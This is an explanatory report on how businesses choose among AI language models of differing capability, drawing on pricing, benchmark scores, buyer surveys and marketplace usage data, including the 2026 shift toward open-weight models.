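# How organizations choose among AI models of differing capability

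## What is an organization choosing when it chooses an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a request in ordinary language and returns text, code or other work. Businesses use them to write software, answer customers, search documents and translate, and can buy access from dozens of companies. Models differ widely in capability, meaning how hard a task they can do and how reliably. They also differ in price, speed and how far a buyer can trust them with confidential data or unsupervised work. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability on sale at a given time. A weaker model is clearly less capable than the best one then on sale, however good it would have looked a year earlier.

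How organizations choose among these models is partly an ordinary market question, but it also affects safety. A company might use or sell a weaker model because it judges the stronger one too dangerous. If customers always go to the most capable model, that company will lose business to less cautious rivals. But if customers often accept less capability in return for a lower price, a faster answer or a supplier they trust, the company can more easily stay with the weaker model.

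### How a model reaches its buyer

Sellers measure model use in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. A company that wants a model inside its own software sends requests through an API, an interface between the two programs, and pays by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the fullest economic study of this trade so far, describes the usual order of prices. Text the model writes costs more than text the customer sends, because the model produces its answer step by step. Text the seller has stored from an earlier request costs least. For example, Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens written, $8 per million tokens sent, and $0.20 per million stored tokens read again for its most capable generally available model, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

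People who use a model through a website or an app more often pay by subscription, a flat fee per person (or per "seat", as companies call it). Fable 5.2 is available through the API and with several of Anthropic's subscription plans for individuals and companies. An API customer saves money on every request it sends to a cheaper model, while a subscriber who stays within the plan's usage limit saves nothing by using one.

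Models also differ in who may run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that the developer need not publish the training data or source code, although many writers call these models "open source". A closed model is available only from its developer or hosts the developer has licensed. Developers can switch from one kind to the other. Meta became known in this field for its open-weight Llama models, but by the time of *Meta Sparks A Price War* (2026) it was charging for access to closed ones.

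Up to two other businesses may stand between a model's developer and its buyer. A host runs the model on its own computers and sells the output. The large hosts are the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and many smaller firms specialize in open-weight models. A marketplace such as OpenRouter offers hundreds of models from many hosts through a single API and charges a fee of about 5%. A customer can buy from the developer, a host or a marketplace. For example, Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and through all three large cloud companies.

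Demirer and colleagues counted 85 developers on OpenRouter by December 2025, of which 75 made open-weight models and 10 made closed ones. Most closed models had a single host. Fourteen open-weight models had ten or more hosts, which competed on price and service. Service can differ greatly even when the model is identical. In about 14% of the study's observations, a host produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model.

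An organization that chooses an AI model is also choosing the service that comes with it. Taboga argues that customers often buy a package that includes computing capacity, contractual assurances and compatibility with software they already own. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a model near the frontier, Kimi K3, but had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Buyers also have smaller terms to consider. Anthropic charges double for a faster version of Fable 5.2 and 10% extra to keep the processing inside the United States. By default, it also retains customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may matter more to a hospital or a bank than any test score.

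### The range on sale in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on each model and records the cost, lists more than 250 models in its *LLM Leaderboard*. It combines nine of its tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the score (Raschka 2026, *aa intelligence index*). The table shows a selection of models, with figures from 23 November to 4 December 2026. The cost and time are averages per task in the index.

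| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per index task | Minutes per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 | 44.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | $3.68 | 37.0 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 43 | $3.27 | 27.4 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 35 | $1.03 | 14.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | $0.26 | 43.7 |
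| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 5 | $1.04 | 4.5 |

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model as the most capable of 74 and the most expensive of 73. The next entry on the November leaderboard scored 62, three points lower, and cost $4.00 a task, less than a sixth of Fable's price. The price gap can be even wider within one company's catalog. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, Muse Ember scores eight points lower than Muse Wonder and costs about a fiftieth as much per task. A higher price doesn't guarantee a better model. Mistral Medium 3.5 costs about seven times as much per task as Muse Ember and scores far lower. On 5 December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* still ranked Fable 5.2 first, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the highest-ranked model from another developer.

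These scores can drop without any change in the model, because the firm revises its tests. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, a score of 66. The same model scores 53 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, which uses a later version of the index. Comparing the old 66 with the new 65 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had stopped improving. Demirer and colleagues add that the scale has no fixed economic meaning, so a step from 20 to 21 may be worth more or less to a customer than a step from 60 to 61.

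A single model can also occupy several places in the range, because many developers let the customer set how much effort it spends before it answers. In September, Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 depending on the setting, and wrote eleven times as much text at the highest setting as at the lowest. The second-highest setting scored one point lower than the highest and cost over a quarter less.

The cost figures are the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks, whether or not the model got them right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A business cares about a broader figure, the cost per completed task, which includes failed attempts and the wages of whoever corrects the result.

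### Better for everyone, or better for some

Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers agree which is better and would all choose it at equal prices. They call products horizontally differentiated when buyers disagree because their needs or tastes differ.

Anthropic's Sonnet models are an example of vertical differentiation. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded Claude 3.7 Sonnet at nearly the same price, so customers had little reason to stay with the older model. Demirer and colleagues found that new Sonnet models took their customers mainly from earlier Sonnets, as one would expect if nearly everyone saw the new version as an improvement. The same launches had little effect on demand for other developers' models, which suggests that customers did not regard those as close substitutes. The researchers call this evidence indirect. A customer tied to another supplier by a contract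 would also have stayed with that supplier.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are an example of horizontal differentiation. In Anthropic's published test results, Fable is well ahead on FrontierCode, a programming test, with 49.1% against 41.1%, while Gemini is slightly ahead on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9% against 51.4%. At equal prices, a software company and an insurer automating its paperwork could reasonably choose different models. Taste also matters. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, and that users may or may not prefer Fable's style. Anthropic itself recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

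If models differ only vertically, a weaker one sells only at a discount, and its developer earns less from each customer to fund the next model. If they also differ horizontally, a model that trails on general capability can keep full-price customers who value another of its qualities. Safety could be such a quality if enough buyers care about it.

### Who makes the choice

Several different people may choose the model. An executive who buys seats for a whole company will look at security terms and existing suppliers. A developer using an API names a model in a line of code and can try another the same afternoon. Employees and consumers with a subscription can pick from a menu, though they may use whatever model appears first.

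Many buyers choose a product with a model inside it, such as an office assistant, a customer service tool, or a coding agent (an agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, calling other software and rereading its own work). The product's maker, rather than the buyer, picks the model and may replace it without the customer noticing. This makes usage figures harder to interpret. When the maker of a popular app changes models, the traffic of thousands of users moves at once, and to an outside observer it looks as if many customers changed their minds.

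The developer also influences which model answers a request. Anthropic's safeguards redirect many requests about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable Opus models, so customers who choose the strongest model sometimes get answers from a weaker one.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on these choices includes surveys of buyers and records of their usage and payments. Researchers can use surveys to ask about reasons and to reach executives whose decisions leave no public trace. But respondents may describe the policy they would like to have, or name a consideration such as security because it sounds responsible. Usage and payment records avoid that problem because they record what buyers did, but they don't include the reasons. A company that sends its requests to a cheap model may have tested five models and found this one good enough, or may never have considered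 another.

OpenRouter, a marketplace of several hundred AI models, publishes the most detailed usage records. The records, which Demirer and colleagues collected from its website, cover nearly every model available through an API. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens in the study. Role-play, in which users converse with invented characters, accounted for about 15%, surely a larger share than in a typical office. People who sign up for such a marketplace are also likely to be unusually willing to switch models.

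To offset this, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* adds records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where more of the customers are established businesses. Azure processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in most of that year. However, Azure offered a limited choice of models. In the period studied, which ended in June 2025 for Azure, its main closed models came from OpenAI and xAI, and it did not yet sell Anthropic's. A customer who used only OpenAI's models on Azure may therefore have had no alternative without changing hosts. The later journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, has the same title but uses only OpenRouter data.

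Ramp, a US company that provides corporate payment cards, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Its data cover American firms that have chosen Ramp, and probably leave out AI that those firms use for free. When a firm buys a model through its general cloud account, Ramp may not be able to tell which model it bought.

Two venture capital firms, Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), survey business buyers and publish widely quoted figures. Demirer and colleagues cite Menlo's estimate that business spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so each has a financial interest in how those companies appear to compare. A result that favors a company the firm has invested in is worth checking against a second source, though the firm's interest doesn't make the result false.

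Such interests are common throughout the field. Taboga notes that Amazon owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent) in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. All three also sell access to models. The 2025 study had four authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft and one of whom was affiliated with Amazon. They disclosed these ties, and their OpenRouter data came from public web pages that others can check.

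### Shares of tokens and shares of dollars

Reports of which models are "winning" usually rest on either a model's share of all tokens or its share of all spending, and the two can differ greatly. On OpenRouter, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured capability, and they had less than 30% of the tokens. If they had exactly 30%, and each of their tokens cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, their share of spending would be about 4%.

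Share of tokens and share of spending can also move in opposite directions. For example, a firm might send 70 million tokens a month to a closed model at $5 per million and 30 million to an open-weight model at $1 per million. The closed model then has 70% of the tokens and 92% of the spending. If the firm shifts its routine work to the open-weight model and its hardest work to a new closed model at $20 per million, with 50 million tokens going to each, the closed share falls to 50% of tokens but rises to 95% of spending.

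Token counts are also flawed because models use very different amounts of text to do the same job. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while the median model wrote 73 million. A wordy model therefore gains token share without doing more work. Agents inflate the count further because they reread their own work at every step, often at the low price for stored text. On Fable 5.2, a token of stored text costs one two-hundredth as much as a token the model writes, yet both count equally in a simple total.

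Dollar figures leave out free use, and they can rise because a supplier raised its price or because customers moved to a more expensive model. But they are a better guide to whether a developer can pay for its research and computers. Token figures are more useful for seeing which models do most of the everyday work, though a model can do much of that work and earn its developer very little.

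## What do business buyers say decides their choice?

Investment firms regularly ask executives how they choose AI models. Since 2025, most respondents have put the quality of a model's work first and its cost second. The rankings vary between surveys, though, because firms ask different people and word their questions differently.

### Reasons for moving to a new model

In autumn 2024, business buyers cited four reasons for moving to a new model about equally often. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with at least 50 employees between 24 September and 8 October for *2024* (2024). When asked why their organizations move to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. Respondents could give more than one reason. Even in a random sample of 600, each figure would have a margin of error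 of about four percentage points, so security's narrow lead may be due to chance.

In the same survey, Menlo Ventures asked how companies select AI applications, such as coding assistants and support chatbots. Only 1% named price, while 30% named measurable value and 26% named an understanding of their particular work. But a buyer who wants value for money is already thinking about price, and respondents blamed implementation costs for 26% of failed pilots. The gap between 44% and 1% probably has more to do with the question and the other available answers than with indifference to price.

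Performance was the most common reason for switching providers in the survey for Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). Between 30 June and 10 July 2025, the firm surveyed 150 technical decision-makers who were building AI applications. Some worked at companies with 5,000 or more employees, and others at startups that had raised at least $5 million. According to heise online's news article *Changing of the guard*, 61% gave performance as a reason for switching, 36% price, and 22% security and compliance. These percentages may be based on only about 17 people, since 11% of respondents had changed vendors in the past year.

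Menlo Ventures concluded that companies switch models for performance rather than price. It reported that when older models become cheaper, builders don't stay with them to save money, and "just move en masse to the best performing one". It cited Claude 4 Sonnet, which reached 45% of Anthropic's users within a month of release, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%. However, Claude 4 Sonnet cost nearly the same as its predecessor, so its rapid adoption is weak evidence that customers would pay extra for a better model. Menlo also has a financial interest in this conclusion because it is an investor in Anthropic, which sells some of the most expensive models.

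### Why the fall in "security" is not a trend

The share of respondents citing security fell from 46% to 22% in the nine months between the two Menlo surveys. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but Menlo changed the survey so much that the drop is only weak evidence that buyers changed their minds.

In 2024, Menlo surveyed IT decision-makers, many of whom would have to answer for a data leak. In 2025, it surveyed people building AI applications, whose success depends on how well their product works. If Menlo had asked the 2024 group the 2025 question, security might have scored much higher.

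The answer options also changed. "Security and safety considerations" in the first survey became "security and compliance" in heise online's account of the second. A buyer worried that a chatbot might give customers dangerous advice could have chosen the first option but might not have chosen the second. The 2024 list also had separate options for performance and expanded capabilities. If the 2025 list combined them, the 61% who chose performance in 2025 should be compared with the share who chose either option in 2024. That share was between 42% and 83%, depending on how many respondents chose both, so it may not have risen at all.

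Buyers may cite security less often as a reason for switching models even though they still require it. Suppose a hospital insists that its supplier keep patient records confidential, and every major supplier agrees to do so. The hospital would then have no reason to switch models over confidentiality, but it would still reject any supplier that refused.

### Accuracy, cost and the kind of work

For its *2025 State of AI Report* (2025), the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed 300 executives in April 2025 at software companies building AI products. The 265 who answered the questions about models were asked about choosing a model rather than replacing one. The table gives the share who placed each consideration in their top three, first for products sold to customers and then for tools used by their own staff.

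| Consideration | Customer-facing products | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 72% |
| Cost | 57% | 74% |
| Ability to customize the model | 41% | 38% |
| Privacy | 34% | 50% |
| Speed of response | 25% | 13% |
| Security audits and service guarantees | 14% | 26% |
| Open source | 9% | 16% |

Accuracy clearly ranked first for customer-facing products. For internal use, cost and accuracy were roughly level, since the two-point gap between them is only about five people. This difference makes commercial sense, because a wrong answer from a product can lose a customer, while an employee can often catch a mistake in an internal draft. The table splits security concerns into two rows, privacy and audits, so neither row is comparable with Menlo's single answer.

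Buyers who put accuracy first don't necessarily want the most capable model. A company that uses a model to sort invoices needs them sorted correctly, and a weaker model may do that as well as a frontier model. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this reasoning among buyers. It draws on a survey for a16z of 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviews with more than two dozen buyers. One buyer said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now", so price had become much more important.

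Like ICONIQ, Wang and colleagues found that companies' choices varied by task. Companies usually wanted a leading model from a well-known developer for work that was highly visible or depended on performance. For simpler or internal tasks, they often chose purely on cost. A developer with a weaker model could compete for such tasks, even among buyers who say accuracy matters most to them.

### Whether cost has become more important

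Cost rose in these rankings between 2024 and 2025. In ICONIQ's previous annual report, it ranked last, behind performance, security, customization and control. A year later it ranked second for customer-facing products. ICONIQ suggested that cheaper models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had made models more interchangeable, which would give buyers more reason to compare prices.

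Earlier interviews by a16z also suggest that buyers gave cost a low priority at first. Wang and Xu (2024) surveyed 70 business leaders and spoke to dozens more for *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*. Even among reasons for using open-weight models, which are often cheaper, cost ranked well below control over data and the ability to customize. One executive said that "getting an accurate answer is worth the money". Many companies were still experimenting at the time, and a high price per request matters less in a small trial than across a whole business.

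There is less evidence of a further rise after 2025. About 300 executives surveyed in December 2025 for ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) again put reliability and accuracy first and cost second. ICONIQ said the leading criteria were consistent with those from six months earlier, and that it had adjusted its comparisons where necessary for differences between the companies in each sample.

ICONIQ surveyed about 305 executives again in the second quarter of 2026. SaaStr (2026), a publication for software founders, reports that privacy, security and service guarantees all rose in the ranking of criteria for choosing a model. It doesn't give cost's rank, but 92% of companies found the true cost of their internal AI hard to predict. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) describes one company that had budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task and saw the cost pass $1.50 as its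 agents retried and corrected their work.

These companies were concerned about cost, but ICONIQ found that the share using Anthropic, an expensive supplier, rose from 51% to 81% in six months. That share includes any company that used Anthropic at all, and most companies used several models, so some may have bought Claude for their hardest tasks and kept a cheaper model for everything else.

The consultancy McKinsey provides a check from outside the venture capital industry, though it has its own interest in AI because it sells advice on the subject. For *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations between 4 May and 8 June. One in five said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their organization's use of AI, with the share ranging from 12% in consumer goods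 and retail to 25% in technology. Sixty percent expected their organization to increase its investment in AI over the next year.

Tinkoff and colleagues also found that the 92 respondents who reported the largest financial gains from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents. One likely reason is that heavy use of AI makes cost a problem even when the work is profitable. The survey did not include a ranking of criteria for choosing a model, and a company with a large bill might use its existing model less instead of switching to a cheaper one. The finding shows that cost matters to many buyers, but a single year's figure can't show whether it matters more than before.

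In *AI Price Wars Miss the Point* (2026), Mickey North Rizza, an analyst at the research firm IDC, argues that results matter more than price, since companies buy AI to improve productivity and decisions and won't be won over by a low price alone. The article cites an IDC survey from March 2026 in which 35% of organizations had difficulty demonstrating a financial return on AI. Because many buyers can't yet measure the results, there is reason to doubt how precisely they can weigh them against price.

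### The newest models and the most familiar vendors

Large companies often want a developer's newest model but prefer to buy applications from vendors they already know. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a16z's survey of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Each company had at least $500 million in annual revenue. In live operations, 78% used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. Of Anthropic's customers in the survey, 75% were running Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time. For applications, 65% of all respondents said they preferred an established vendor's product when one was available.

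Respondents said they preferred established vendors for applications, rather than models, because of trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing software. A bank might buy Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its whole staff, without choosing the underlying model, because Microsoft already runs the bank's email and the bank's security team has already approved the supplier. The bank's engineers might choose a model directly, such as the newest Claude model, and use it through the API.

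The two percentages also describe different groups. Three quarters of Anthropic's 44 customers is 33 companies, and 35 of the 100 respondents did not express a preference for established vendors. All 33 could be among those 35, in which case no company held both preferences. There was probably some overlap, but these figures don't prove it.

Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's customers were more attached to older models, and that 46% had its newest models, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro, in live use. Many had adopted earlier versions when they first bought AI and said these still worked well enough. A large company can keep using a weaker model for some time, although these customers stayed with a developer that also sold a frontier model.

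Similarly, 64% of Menlo Ventures' 2024 respondents favored established vendors for applications. But 56% of the technology executives in Mayfield's *Follow the Money* (2026) said they were moving money from older vendors to companies built around AI. Mayfield, a venture capital firm that backs startups, surveyed 266 executives from its own network. The answers are compatible, because a company can prefer its existing vendors and still move part of its budget elsewhere when those vendors offer nothing suitable.

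Stated preferences have also moved toward closed models. In early 2024, 46% of the leaders surveyed by Wang and Xu preferred open-weight models, often because they did not want to send confidential data to a closed model's developer. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that over a third now preferred closed models and that this share had risen steadily. Respondents cited the speed at which closed models were improving, a shortage of AI specialists on their staff and, to the researchers' surprise, data security. About 80% were comfortable getting a model directly from its developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. Security still mattered to these buyers, but many had come to trust developers they once avoided, which could help explain why so few of Menlo's 2025 respondents switched providers over security.

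Over a third is well short of a majority, and the rest may prefer open-weight models or have no preference. Use leaned more heavily toward closed models than preference did. Menlo Ventures estimated that its 2025 respondents ran only 13% of their AI workloads on open-weight models. It attributed this to the models' weaker performance, the difficulty of running them and reluctance to use Chinese companies' APIs.

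### How far executives can speak for their companies

None of the investment firms can claim a representative sample. An outside company recruited a16z's 2026 respondents from its own database, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent businesses that are advanced in their use of AI. ICONIQ's respondents include some of the companies it has invested in. With 100 respondents, the 65% preference for established vendors would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, even if the sample were random.

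Some of the answers executives give about use can be checked against other data, but there is no such check on the reasons they give. The research company Yipit tracks about 1,000 medium-sized and large businesses. Its figures, which Wang and colleagues cite, show about 85% using OpenAI and nearly 55% using Anthropic. Yipit counts applications as well as API use, so we would expect its numbers to be somewhat higher.

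Executives may also know why their company approved a supplier but not why a developer picked one of that supplier's models for a particular task, so they may overstate how much security and contract terms affect everyday choices.

The people who use the tools may also disagree with those who buy them. Wang and colleagues report an earlier a16z survey in which software developers rated how likely they were to recommend Microsoft's Copilot. Its score fell by 48 points after the same developers tried Cursor, a rival coding tool. An executive who prefers established vendors may have staff who would choose differently, or would after trying an alternative.

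A ranking also doesn't show how much of one quality a buyer would trade for another. Two companies may both put accuracy first and cost second, yet one would pay ten times as much to halve its error rate and the other would not pay double. They would give the same answers in every survey described here, and the difference would show only in what they bought.

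## How capable are the models that businesses actually use?

According to usage records, businesses send most of their text to models well below the frontier. In 2025, most of that text went to closed models. By late November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but most of the spending there still went to closed models. Anthropic's revenue had also grown twelvefold in a year.

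### Weighting capability by use

A list of the models on sale doesn't show which ones are used most, because some handle trillions of tokens and others almost none. Demirer and colleagues gave each token on OpenRouter the Intelligence Index score of the model that processed it, then ranked the tokens from the lowest score to the highest. Suppose a marketplace handles 100 tokens, with 60 going to a model that scores 0.3, 30 to one that scores 0.5 and 10 to one that scores 0.7. The middle token scores only 0.3, although the middle model scores 0.5.

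The researchers used a 2025 version of the index, with a scale from 0 to 1, so their scores aren't comparable with those from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.08, and GPT-4, which followed it as the most capable model on sale, scored 0.24. The median score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. In December, about 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7.

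Buyers moved quickly to new models, but mostly to middling ones. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none had been on sale in February. The model handling the median token scored close to the median for models released in the previous six months, which was just over 0.4.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the extra capability of a frontier model doesn't justify its price. That is plausible, but some developers may never have tried a frontier model, and others may have used whatever an app offered them for free.

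The later journal version, quoted at length in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, treats the rising median as a sign that firms used falling prices "to purchase better, not just cheaper, AI". This reading is supported by the average price per token, which stayed roughly level while capability rose. But the median can rise without any firm upgrading. New customers who start with a recent model push it up, and so does growth in programming, which uses stronger models than most other work. The OpenRouter data are mostly totals for each model, so they don't show how much of the rise came from existing customers.

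Missing scores are a smaller problem. Artificial Analysis had scored fewer than half of the models on OpenRouter, but those models handled 87% of the tokens. Even if every unscored model were weaker than every scored one, the median across all tokens would fall only to about the 43rd percentile of the scored tokens. Demirer and colleagues also found that demand on Azure was not concentrated on frontier models, although Azure's customers had fewer models to choose from.

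### Capability by kind of work

OpenRouter sorts a random sample of requests into categories such as programming, law and translation. From 7 November to 6 December 2025, the models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, weighted by use. The average was 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Even the programming average was far below the score of the best model on sale.

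Programmers adopted new models quickly. Claude 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5 each took first place in the programming category soon after launch. But then Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead, a model that its developer, xAI, had promoted for its speed and low price.

What buyers paid had little to do with how important the work was. Legal work cost an average of $0.16 per million tokens sent and translation $0.17, while search engine optimization (getting web pages to appear higher in search results) cost $1.40. Yet a mistake in a contract will usually do more harm than a badly ranked web page. A cheap model may have been good enough for the legal work, or most of the legal requests may have been simple.

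One model may largely explain the low average for translation. Economists measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Translation scored close to 8,000 over 2025, which implies that a single model typically had nearly 90% of the tokens. If one large app accounted for much of that traffic, the average reflects that app's choice of model more than the choices of translators in general.

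The Intelligence Index also doesn't measure how well these models translate. Its eight tests covered academic knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, following instructions and reasoning over long documents. A business that uses a model scoring 0.32 for translation may get translations as good as those from a model scoring 0.7. The tests also left out tone, speed, reliability and the protection of confidential data.

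Buyers seem to value something the index doesn't measure, since closed models accounted for most of the tokens used throughout 2025 despite their much higher prices. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models may be better at things the tests don't cover, or that buyers may value open-weight models less because of an unfamiliar brand, privacy concerns or limited customer support.

### What happens when a new model arrives

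Demirer and colleagues studied six model launches on OpenRouter in 2025 to see whether new models take customers from existing ones. They tracked daily use of the new model and the five most popular existing ones from 20 days before each launch to 20 days after.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the most capable models, on 24 February. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Many customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet was released.

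Cheaper models had a different effect. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model below the frontier, on 5 February. OpenRouter's total traffic grew roughly in step with the new model's, and no leading rival clearly lost traffic, so Gemini seems to have added new use. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week of its launch in late August, while Claude 4 Sonnet's traffic continued on its earlier trend.

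Not every launch fits the pattern in which strong models replace existing ones and cheap models add new use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model, but it gained users gradually, while growth in the use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model leveled off. On Azure, the share of customers using the existing popular models fell steeply right after OpenAI's GPT-4o launched in May 2024.

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the existing models would have continued on their earlier trends if the new one had not appeared. The researchers name two conditions for this. First, nothing else changed demand at the same time, as a large new customer joining OpenRouter in launch week would. Second, the launch didn't force anyone to switch, as it would have if OpenRouter had withdrawn the old model and moved its traffic to the new one.

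The launch of Grok Code Fast 1 fits the first condition poorly, because the model was free on Roo Code, a popular coding app. The jump in use therefore shows how much people used it for free, but is much weaker evidence of what they would have paid for.

Rapid growth also makes it harder to tell whether a new model is taking customers from a rival, because the rival's use can hold steady or rise even as it loses customers it would otherwise have won. Demirer and colleagues found no unusual jump in OpenRouter's total tokens at any major launch except Grok's. If Gemini 2.0 Flash did create new use, it was too little to stand out from the overall trend. The 20-day window also misses companies that take months to approve a new model.

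MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where one of the researchers presented this work, calls it surprising that older models kept so many users on a marketplace where switching is easy. It suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, that developers may have built their software around a particular model, or that the models may suit different needs.

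Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs AI Gateway, a marketplace similar to OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes demand for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as "new rather than diverted" because use of Moonshot's earlier models fell only slightly. K3 therefore probably didn't draw mainly on existing Kimi customers, but it may have taken work from Claude or another rival.

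### Open-weight models took over most of the tokens

In Demirer and colleagues' data, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August. It then fell back to about a quarter by December, when the data end, as Grok Code Fast 1 and other closed xAI models became popular.

The balance changed much more in 2026. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 20 January 2025, 62% a year later, and 23% in the week of 20 July 2026. Over those 18 months, the four companies' weekly volume still grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Between January and July 2026, their volume almost tripled, while the volume of all other models grew nearly sixteenfold. Those other models include closed ones from smaller developers, so the remaining 77% is not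 all open-weight.

According to the most recent figures, from OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Total traffic rose over the same period from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion. Closed models lost two thirds of their share, but their traffic still grew fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion.

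Vercel's records show a similar change. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts the share at 56% in August, and heise online (2026) reported in October that it had passed 70% for the first time.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, puts the share of open-weight models far lower, at 19% of business use, up from 11% a year earlier. The table compares these models' share of tokens or use with their share of spending.

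| Where and when | Share of tokens or use | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Businesses in Menlo's report, 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. Vercel's July figures count only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and value each request at the developer's list price, without discounts. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a low figure for open-weight models. But the marketplaces' customers are more willing to try unfamiliar models, which probably explains more of the wide gap between Menlo's figure and the marketplaces'.

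OpenRouter's figure also depends heavily on a single model. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 77.8 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2026, down 28% from the week before. That implies about 108 trillion the previous week, roughly two fifths of all OpenRouter traffic at the time. If a few large apps replaced that model, the open-weight share could change by many percentage points.

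### Is an open-weight model a weaker model?

Organizations that move to open-weight models need not lose much capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model was three Intelligence Index points behind the best closed one, at 60% of the price. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months. According to Mozilla, either kind can handle work that would take a person less than eight hours, but closed models have the advantage on longer tasks. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate of the lag agrees with one by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla also says the gap "resets every release cycle", so it can widen whenever a closed developer releases a new model.

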